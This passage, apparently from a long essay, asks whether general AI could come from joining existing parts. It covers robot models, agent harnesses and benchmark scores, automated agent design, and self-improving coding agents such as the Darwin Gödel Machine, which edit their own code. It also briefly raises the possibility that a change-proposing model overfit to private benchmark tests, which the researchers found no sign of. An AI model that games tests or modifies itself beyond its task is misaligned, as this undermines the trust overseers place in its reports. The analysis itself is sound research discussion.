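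One reason for the split is that a large model responds too slowly to keep a robot balanced or stop a glass from slipping. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, gave its 2025 system Helix a planner with 7 billion parameters that updates seven to nine times a second, and a controller with 80 million parameters that updates 200 times a second. Figure trained the two together, so the interface between them is a list of numbers learned in training, and engineers did not write it by hand or assign meanings to the numbers.

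ER 2 and its action model have a more conventional interface, which makes either part easier to replace but brings back the problem of having the planner judge from video whether the controller has finished. If the planner moves on too early, the next step starts from the wrong place. In Hansen and Xu's tests, ER 2 correctly identified which fifth of a task the robot had reached in 57.4% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. It was much better at finding when a key event happened, with 91.3% accuracy.

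In the model card for On-Device 2, DeepMind also advises developers to use older, low-level control software beneath the model to avoid collisions, keep balance and control force. Engineers already have reliable methods for these jobs, and one mistake can injure someone, so there is little reason to make a network learn them.

Integration therefore takes much less work than it did, but it is still necessary. Watson's engineers combined more than a hundred techniques, while a 2026 robot may need two or three large models and a few controllers. Four parts have at most six interfaces between them. But each part now comes from a huge training run, and changing what it can do often means retraining it.

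### The argument against gluing modalities together

Many developers hope to reach AGI by covering enough modalities, which are types of data such as text, images or sound. In *AGI is Not Multimodal*, Benjamin Spiegel argues that this produces "a patchwork AGI" that only appears general. Spiegel thinks such models succeeded because they scaled well on available hardware, and that they offer no thoughtful solution to the problem of intelligence. He predicts that the strategy will not produce, in the near term, human-level AGI that can reason about movement, plan motion and coordinate with other people. He recommends starting from a body that interacts with its surroundings and letting the separate handling of sight or language emerge from that interaction.

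If Spiegel is right, combining the commenter's parts would not produce general capability, because every part would lack the understanding that people get from acting in the world.

The best reply is that robot models are no longer patchworks in this sense. RT-2 used the same network for words, images and movements, and its web training helped its robot handle unfamiliar objects. That shouldn't have happened if the network had processed each modality separately. These models also learn from physical action, through thousands of hours of robot data, so a developer can accept much of what Spiegel says about embodiment and conclude that multimodal training needs more of this data.

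This reply counts strongly against the word "patchwork" but less against the prediction. VLAs still get most of their general knowledge from text and pictures and learn to act afterwards, which is the order Spiegel objects to. They generalise worst to unfamiliar actions, where that order would be expected to do the most harm, but a shortage of robot data would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train one model mainly through interaction and another mainly on web data, with similar amounts of computing, and compare them on movements neither had practised.

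### Where AI could save time

End-to-end training changes how AI would have to help for the bootstrapping claim to hold. If a general system came from joining finished parts, an AI that wrote good interface code could do much of the joining. For a VLA, the slow steps are collecting robot data and training on it. SayCan's demonstrations took ten robots eleven months to collect, and better code would not have shortened that time by much.

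AI can also help with data by replacing some real trials. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes how DeepMind used its language model Gemini 4 Argon in developing Gemini Robotics 2.5. Argon turned a scene recorded by real cameras into thousands of simulated trials and helped researchers work out from video why a task had failed. Infobae reports that robots could learn new tasks in weeks instead of months. The speedup can't be credited to Argon alone, because the developers also used real demonstrations and 5,000 hours of touch data. People still tested the results on physical robots.

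## Language models given memory, tools and a controlling program

A language-model agent is a language model combined with a controlling program that gives it tools and memory. A programmer can connect these parts without training a new network or buying a robot, so building agents is the quickest serious attempt so far to make a general system from existing parts.

### One cycle of an agent

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe an agent's work as a repeating cycle:

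1. The harness shows the model part of its surroundings, such as the text of a web page.
2. The agent updates its memory.
3. The model plans what to do next.
4. The model chooses an action, often a call to a tool, and the harness carries it out.
5. The result goes into the next memory update, and the cycle starts again.

They write the memory update as M_t = μ(M_{t−1}, O_t, Z_{t−1}, E_{t−1}). The new memory depends on the old memory, the new observation (O), the previous plan (Z) and the result of the last action (E). The model's parameters don't change between cycles, so the agent can use what happened earlier only if the harness has kept it.

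Suppose someone asks an agent how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial of acne patients in early 2018. The model outputs a web search query, and the harness runs it and returns the results. The model picks a likely trial, records its name and outputs a command to open the page. It checks the dates in the next cycle and reads the enrolment figure, 90, in the one after. If it had opened the wrong trial and recorded it as the right one, every later cycle would have built on the mistake.

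The model does the reasoning in this example, but the outcome also depends on decisions the harness designer made, such as how much of the earlier work to keep, how to report a failed search, and when to stop.

### Auto-GPT and the first GAIA results

Auto-GPT, an open-source program from spring 2023, put OpenAI's model GPT-4 into a loop of this kind. It appealed to users because they could state a goal and let the program work out the steps and choose the tools.

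*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark published that November, measured how well this worked. Its 466 questions, including the one about the acne trial, are simple for people but take several steps, and each has one short answer. Level 1 questions generally need at most five steps and one tool, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions may need any number of steps and tools.

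| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Time per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 11 seconds |
| Auto-GPT, using GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 39 seconds |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 minutes |

Over all three levels, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins about 15%. Weighted by the number of questions in each level, Auto-GPT scored about 5% and GPT-4 alone about 4%. Auto-GPT's loop and tools had therefore added almost nothing, although it took about 40 times longer than GPT-4 alone on Level 1. On Level 2, where chaining steps together should have helped most, Auto-GPT answered about one of 245 questions correctly.

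Mialon and colleagues suspected that Auto-GPT performed poorly partly because of how it called GPT-4, including the prompts and settings it used. If so, the components were poorly integrated, since the same model did much better when a person selected its plugins. But that person was making some of the decisions that Auto-GPT was supposed to automate. The comparison suggests that GPT-4 could use tools but could not yet reliably decide which ones it needed.

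### GAIA scores since 2023

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a best score of 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. By June 2026, scores on the two easier levels were close to human scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports 84.9% on Level 1 for GPT-5.5 and 86.0% on Level 2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Starace did not test Level 3. The answers to the test questions are public, so the models may have memorised some of them.

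Both scores came from a simple harness in which the model writes a plan, then follows it in a new session. This harness is barely more complex than Auto-GPT's loop, so most of the rise since 2023 probably came from better models. The rise took about two and a half years, far less than the 2023 commenter's decade but too long for a fast takeoff.

Mialon and colleagues suggested that a system able to solve the GAIA benchmark would arguably count as a competent general AI. That now looks too generous, because GAIA's questions have short factual answers and require no interaction with websites beyond clicking. An agent could score perfectly without ever booking a meeting or uploading a file.

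### Separating the model from the harness

Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed is one way to separate their contributions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for agents that repair software. With mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small harness, the success rate rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. With a larger harness, SWE-agent plus added tools, it rose by a similar 24 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

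The survey also compares harnesses for the same model. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8%. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, even though part of that difference may come from combining two versions of the model. Harnesses may therefore matter less as models improve, but the figures come from different publishers who may have run their tests differently.

Starace tested this idea directly, with five models in three harnesses, and predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The results did not support the prediction. The largest gap in the study was for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, which scored 56% on Level 2 of GAIA in a basic loop and 84% in a harness where it also planned and reviewed its work. These scores exclude runs spoiled by a technical fault.

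The 28-point gap can't all be credited to planning and review, because the basic loop also had different web search tools. The harness that only planned had the same tools as the one that planned and reviewed, and it helped Opus by a similar amount, so better tools may explain much of the gap.

The choice of harness made little difference for some models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one harness and 49.7% in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% in the first and 37.0% in the second, but the higher score came with a setting that let the model reason for longer.

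### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest example of a harness changing a score is from 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games, and a player's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people.

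The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Between requests, a model can carry forward any notes it writes, but it loses the private reasoning behind them. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning between requests and shortens a long history by summarising it, which developers call compaction.

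ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
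| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different rows. The gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score, and every run cost less than the corresponding run in the Standard harness. On games that Astra solved with both setups, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

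OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already explained why this might happen, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to interpret the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This was the company's own test, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with it.

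The gap shows that a poor interface can hide much of what a model can do. The adapter let Astra continue its earlier work but gave it no hints about the games and no program for solving them. The change was quick to make because OpenAI already used both settings in its products.

However, the 99.9% also depended on the model. Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two features, although the comparison is rough because OpenAI tested it on a different set of games. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the newer model was far better even with less help. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison attributes the whole difference to the new model, when part of it came from the harness.

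TNW also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level. If this result holds up, a suitable harness can make up for a large difference between models. But completing a level is easier than completing it in few moves, so the result may not be equivalent to Astra's score.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols, and used another to check its predictions against the game. It made and combined these components while it played, and no person designed these particular ones. This is a small example of what the bootstrapping claim requires. But the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, so the model could quickly find out whether its code worked.

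OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are much simpler and more closed than the real world. The result is also not evidence that Astra can remember things for months. The adapter preserved its reasoning during the test, which is much easier than learning a job and remembering it the next year.

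### Five models in four harnesses

The Astra comparison involves one model and one benchmark. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, combined four harnesses with five models and tested every pair on three benchmarks. Results varied most on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The table gives the share of 63 tasks that each pair completed.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
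|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 10% | 6% | 8% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 6 to 27 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 43 to 54 points. The model therefore mattered more on these tasks, but the harness could still reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 5 scored 8 points higher than Astra in OpenHands but 30 points lower in PI.

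Li and colleagues read matched attempts to find out why. The models started nearly all the repairs themselves, and they usually succeeded if the harness reported the problem in a usable form. PI puts no default time limit on commands, so in 34 attempts across two benchmarks the agent waited indefinitely for its last command to finish. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. This ended 48 attempts by Kimi K3, which kept sending an editing command without the text to insert. In one, Kimi had finished a design that worked in two other harnesses, but OpenHands stopped the attempt before Kimi had written any code.

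These are the same kind of fault that limited OK-Robot, which had good parts but couldn't detect a failed grip. They are much easier to fix in software, where a time limit or a clearer error message may be enough. But Watson's engineers found that the value of one part depended on the others, and this is still true of agents. A harness that suits one model may limit the performance of its replacement, so developers have to test the whole system again after an upgrade.

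A company's own harness was not always the best for its model. OpenAI's Codex did not give Astra its highest score on any of the three benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of them. Spending more didn't reliably raise scores either. On Terminal-Bench 4, Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower.

A smaller experiment found no clear average advantage for any harness. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 programming tasks in Anthropic's harness and in a neutral one. The model scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's harness on tasks from existing software projects and almost 24 points higher on contest problems. These differences nearly cancelled out in the average because there were about three times as many project tasks. An average can therefore hide how much the harness matters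 for each kind of work.

### Whether memory was a finished part in 2023

The 2023 commenter counted working memory among the parts that already existed. *A Definition of AGI* (2025, lead author Dan Hendrycks) offers a way to check this claim. It defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and it divides that standard into ten abilities worth 10 points each. Four of these abilities relate directly to the commenter's list.

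| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Total for all ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

Working memory means holding information in mind while using it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for working memory in text and none for sound. For images, GPT-4 scored zero and GPT-5 scored 25%. The commenter was therefore right about text, but the "scratch" space for three-dimensional relationships was much less developed. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) cites a test of spatial memory on which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, still below the average person.

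Long-term storage is a bigger problem for the argument. Both models scored zero on every part of it, including remembering exact wording and the meaning of an experience. Khoja and Hiscott explain that a model's parameters are fixed after training, so it doesn't carry what it learned in one session into the next. They expect ordinary research to close most of the other gaps, but think lasting memory needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

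A harness can supply external memory by saving notes in a file or a searchable database. Programmers could do this in 2023, so in one sense the component already existed. In a forum discussion, someone who knew chatbot developers reported that such databases had been useful but became too slow to search as the memory grew. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, regards long context windows and external storage as ways to fake persistence. A model with these aids is like an office worker who can't form new memories but keeps a notebook. The worker could look up last week's instructions but wouldn't get quicker at the job with practice.

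Whether this matters depends on the task. A notebook may be enough for finding a customer's address, but a general system also has to improve at unfamiliar work and identify which notes it needs. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) review newer memory systems and find that they store more information and retrieve it more accurately, but that the memory is still mostly outside the model. On this evidence, the commenter could have found a prototype of long-term memory in the 2023 papers, but not a finished component.

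Adding up the definition's scores makes this gap look small. A system with perfect scores on the other nine abilities would total 90%, even if it could never retain anything new. Reynolds objects that such a system would hardly be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses averages that a single very low score pulls down sharply. If the abilities depend on one another, these averages are closer to how a combined system would behave, because a task fails when one of its necessary steps always fails.

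### The case for synergy

The best argument that agents could still improve quickly is that each new ability makes the others more useful. A writer who had studied human thought for more than two decades made this argument in a forum discussion in 2024, soon after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. The writer proposed the term "real AGI" for a system that reasons, reflects on its own thinking, acts autonomously and keeps learning. Such a system could store the results of slow reasoning and use them to reason faster next time. It could also reflect on its mistakes to decide what was worth learning.

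The writer thought that adding these abilities would be fairly easy compared with inventing language models, because each ability could rely mostly on the model itself. For example, a developer can make an agent by repeatedly asking a model to take the next step towards a goal. The writer also argued that long tasks don't require near-perfect steps, since people complete them by frequently checking and correcting their work. In a later discussion, the writer expected a system of this kind within five years, perhaps sooner.

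One critic replied that connecting AI subsystems is harder than this suggests, because the connections would have to be learned, and that a single system trained as a whole might well reach general intelligence first. The writer, who had worked on two large projects of this kind, agreed that they had been a nightmare but thought a language model's general intelligence made it much better at controlling other parts.

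Another participant took a position in between. Engineers know from experience that making many components work together is laborious, but a capable team can usually do it if the parts are compatible in principle. On this view, integration takes a predictable amount of work. The participant had earlier expected language models to gain vision quickly, while sceptics thought it would take more than five years. By the time of the discussion, the leading models had it.

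The test results give the synergy argument some support. When Astra could keep its reasoning, it solved more of the games with less computation, so memory and reasoning strengthened each other. Auto-GPT is a counterexample, since tools and a loop made almost no difference to GPT-4's total score on GAIA. Perhaps synergy becomes large only when the model is good enough to control the other parts, though the two cases used different tasks and harnesses.

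The critic who thought that connections must be learned was also partly right. According to OpenAI, its models learn during training to work with access to their earlier reasoning. The two settings worked so well partly because they restored the model's training conditions. So OpenAI had already done much of the integration before anyone changed the harness. Developers can add a tool in software, but a model may need new training to use it well.

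The speed of this progress is less certain than its direction. A sceptic in the later discussion pointed out that researchers had described step-by-step reasoning in a 2022 paper, but a model that used it systematically took about two more years, even though the idea was simple. The sceptic also said that systems with more interacting parts are harder to test and train. The advocate of synergy conceded that, without breakthroughs in learning and memory, a "real AGI" might take as much as three years to start doing substantial work. That is much longer than a fast takeoff, which would take months.

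The participant who called integration predictable said it might go faster because a system can help more with the remaining work as it gets closer to AGI. Even a team that stopped before reaching AGI might therefore make it easy for others to finish. This is the bootstrapping claim again, and it depends on whether AI can improve harnesses and models with less and less help from people.

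## Automatic search for better AI designs

People wrote the harnesses compared in the previous section, and the scores often depended on details such as a time limit or the wording of an error message. A program that can propose a design, test it and build on what works could search for better details automatically. If it could also redesign itself, it would be a small version of the chain reaction in the criticality argument.

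### A procedure for finding AGI by search

Two forum comments about how close AI is to criticality describe almost the same way to set up such a search. A developer would need:

1. A very broad set of tests, many of them existing games, that cover sight, sound, reading and a robot's sense of its own position.
2. A score that rewards generality. A design would earn many points for new tasks that combine lessons from several earlier ones, and extra points for being simple and for using the same parts in different tasks.
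3. A library of modules taken from most published AI papers, and a simple file format for stating which module sends its output to which.
4. A learning program that fills in this file, receives the score of the resulting system, and tries again.

For example, the program might connect a speech recogniser to a language model, find that the system forgets earlier requests, and score higher after adding a memory module. Once the search works, the developer adds another test, filling in the file so that it produces a better designer of AI systems, and the search then also works on improving itself.

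The comments concede that people would first have to do a great deal of work building the tests, writing the framework and filling the library. Many published systems also depend on hand-made changes that only a few specialists know how to make, and training each candidate would take a lot of computing. One of the comments compares the project to building a nuclear weapon, where anything below critical mass fails. Another participant noted that people make all the improvements in the early stages, so the multiplication factor k would start close to zero.

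This procedure automates the choice between modules but leaves most of the integration to people, unless AI also writes the framework. That integration is much of what the 2023 commenter wanted AI to do. CALO's and Watson's engineers spent years getting parts to work together, whereas this procedure starts from a library in which the parts already fit. It also relies on the tests to recognise AGI, and the standard that GAIA proposed soon looked too easy.

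### Checking the cost estimate

One commenter guesses that a general system might need 10 trillion parameters, but admits to inventing the number. If one Nvidia H100 processor card, which the commenter prices at $33,000, holds 10 billion parameters during training, the system needs 1,000 cards, which cost $33 million. The commenter adds that a developer would need many clusters of this size to test designs in parallel, and that the estimate is probably right to within a factor of ten.

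The division is correct, but $33 million only buys enough memory to hold the model. Training it is a separate cost. By the rule used earlier for Gato, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Another common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which here means 200 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹³ parameters × 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

If each card manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 1,000 cards would need 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 950 years.

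Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. If 5% are active and the number of tokens stays the same, training takes 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 48 years on 1,000 cards. A search has to repeat this training for every design it tries. The last row of the table assumes 80 designs, as many as a real search described below produced.

| Designs to train | Time on 1,000 cards | Cards needed to finish in a year | Price of those cards |
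|---|---|---|---|
| One, all parameters active | 950 years | 950,000 | $31 billion |
| One, 5% active | 48 years | 48,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 80, 5% active | 3,800 years | 3.8 million | $125 billion |

Even with sparse models, trying 80 designs in a year would take 3,800 clusters of the size in the comment. The calculation assumes that the cards run without interruption at about 40% of their top speed and that 200 trillion useful tokens exist. It leaves out buildings, electricity, networking and failed runs. But the owner could use the cards for other work afterwards, and newer cards are faster.

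A sensible developer would train small versions of the designs first. This could eliminate most of them, although a design that does well when small may not be the best when large. Using the library could reduce training even further, because its modules are already trained and need little more training if the search only changes how they connect. But earlier cases suggest that some connections have to be learned. OpenAI's models, for example, learned in training to use their earlier reasoning.

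### Neural architecture search

AI researchers had already tried an automatic search of this kind on a smaller scale. In neural architecture search, a program chooses the layout of a neural network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained a controller network to propose layouts for networks that recognise small images. The system trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy on images held back from training, and used the result to adjust the controller.

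Their search tried 12,800 network designs on 800 graphics processors. Google researchers later reported that it took 28 days, equivalent to about 61 years on one processor. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, only 0.09 percentage points below the previous best network of a similar type.

Researchers soon found ways to search with far less computation. A 2018 method called ENAS took less than a day on a single processor, because all the candidate networks shared one set of parameters and didn't have to be trained from scratch. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared ENAS with random search. Their program picked layouts at random, dropped the weak ones early, and did at least as well as ENAS on both of the standard tests they used.

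Random search can perform this well only if many of the available layouts are good. Researchers decided which layouts were available, so much of the credit belongs to them. An automatic designer should beat random choice from the same options before anyone credits it with design skill. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) view the history more favourably in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, writing that the best image networks of one common type came from architecture search rather than manual design.

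### Agents designed by another agent

Hu and colleagues avoided the cost of training by searching for better code around an unchanged model. In their method, Meta Agent Search, a language model called the meta agent writes new agents as short Python programs. It reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea, writes the code, and checks twice that the idea is new. The system then tests the agent, gives the meta agent up to five chances to fix errors, and adds the agent and its score to the archive. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls this common pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate".

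The team used GPT-4 as the meta agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 to run the agents it designed. A search lasted 25 rounds for ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, and 30 rounds for each of the other tests. Each search cost a few hundred dollars in fees for OpenAI's models and needed no graphics processors.

| Test | Best agent designed by people | Best agent found by search |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 8.0% | 13.7% |
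| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0% | 53.4% |
| Questions on many subjects | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6% | 34.6% |

The gains in reading and mathematics are clear, but the other three are small enough that the margins of error overlap. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer the science and multi-subject questions, so better organisation could not help much.

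In the ARC search, a program also combined parts it had invented. In round 3 the meta agent wrote an agent that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best. Rounds 5, 11 and 12 produced separate ideas for giving feedback on an answer. None scored especially well at first, but the best agent combined all three. This is automatic integration, but every part was a way of prompting the same language model, so the parts were far easier to join than a camera and a gripper.

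The designs also worked on tasks outside the search. An agent designed for one set of mathematics problems scored 69.5% on another set, while the best hand-designed agent scored 43.6%. On reading comprehension, the best mathematics agent scored 71.9, which beat the hand-designed agents but not those the search had produced for reading.

Changing the model improved scores on ARC more than the search did. One hand-designed agent rose from 6.7% with GPT-3.5 to 39.3% with Claude Sonnet, a gain of almost 33 points. The best agent from the search scored 48.3% with Claude Sonnet, 9 points higher than the hand-designed agent.

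Meta Agent Search could not improve its own method because the meta agent stayed the same. Hu and colleagues proposed a self-improving version as future work.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The same three researchers helped build that version. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that edits its own code. They named it partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. One round works as follows:

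1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scorers that have produced few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks and, if it does well enough, more.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

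The first agent had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only show or replace whole files. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems reported in Python software, and Polyglot contains exercises in six programming languages. To separate the effects of different parts of the method, they also ran versions with one part removed.

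| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30% |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

The archive mattered because some useful changes lowered the score at first. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their parents. A system that always built on its latest version could not return to an earlier one after a bad change.

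These scores come from parts of each benchmark. A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to keep one that is high partly by chance. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored lower, at 30.7%, and the starting agent scored 14.2%, so the gain was about 16 points instead of 24.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for a version without self-improvement. Testing was probably the largest expense, since trying one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. The $22,000 total is still far less than the cost of training a large model.

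The agents learned to edit single lines, make several attempts at a task, have a model choose the best attempt, and take earlier failures into account. People had already built most of these features into other harnesses. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the final agent scored 59.5%. But mini-SWE-agent, the deliberately small harness from the previous section, scored 52.8% with the same model. The comparison is rough because the task sets may differ, but it suggests that much of the 40-point gain came from catching up with a simple harness that people had written.

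Transfer to other tasks was uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. When the underlying model was changed, the Polyglot agent did little better than the starting agent. It scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent, and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but gains of just over one point are weak support.

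The model that proposed changes could read the benchmark's private tests for the failed tasks, so it might have suggested changes that fitted those tests too closely. Zhang and colleagues inspected the records and found no sign of this. The transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot is further evidence against it.

### AlphaEvolve and programs that a computer can score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a similar loop to improve other programs instead of itself. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model makes altered copies of the better ones, an evaluator scores the copies, and the process repeats.

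Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on a 1969 discovery. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses of AlphaEvolve, including scheduling data-centre jobs and designing circuits. The result most relevant to criticality is that AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. It made a routine used in that training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

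This is a feedback loop, because an AI system sped up the training of its own successors. But for the loop to sustain itself, each 1% saving would have to lead to at least one more saving of the same size. Training a model slightly faster doesn't obviously make it better at finding the next saving, and people still chose the next problem, so a single 1% gain is not evidence that k is near 1.

People also have to prepare each problem. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the method to calculations on encrypted data, a programmer supplies instructions based on expert knowledge, a first version of the code, and an evaluator. The mathematicians and other AlphaEvolve users studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out the goals and hidden constraints that would lead the system to valid solutions. This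 is a serious difficulty for the forum procedure, since a score for generality would be much harder to define than a count of multiplications.

Others could copy the method quickly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, and reports good results with models that anyone can download. Only the search method transfers between problems, since a faster way to multiply matrices doesn't help design a circuit. Each problem also has its own limit, because a search can't improve on the best possible program.

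### Later self-improving coding agents

Several groups have built on the Darwin Gödel Machine or worked on the same idea in parallel. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that SICA, a self-improving coding agent from 2025, went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench problems in 15 rounds. SICA wrote itself a better editor and tools for finding where a program defines a name. The rise is too large to be chance, but the final figure is imprecise because there were only 50 problems. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would score below 43% or above 57% about a third of the time.

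*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes two other changes to how the search chooses what to build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform, because an agent with a modest score may still produce good descendants. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewing agent that gives feedback before the full test, and it improves the reviewer and the coder together. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

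The highest score collected in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) is 78.3% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench Verified, by an agent that also scored 93.3% on Polyglot. That agent ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model much newer than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. The paper also lists 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on the same 60 tasks, with a third model. Because the agents used different models, these scores don't show whether the newer loops are better at improving themselves. mini-SWE-agent, described in the previous section, reached 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5 and no self-improvement.

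*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own harness, especially its tools, while working on a problem rather than through a separate search. If this is reliable, a developer would not need a two-week run to adapt a harness to a new kind of work.

### Letting the system edit its own improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the instructions o1 followed to diagnose failures and propose improvements. It also depended on editing an agent's code being a coding task, so that practice at the coding benchmark helped with self-improvement in a way that getting better at writing poetry would not.

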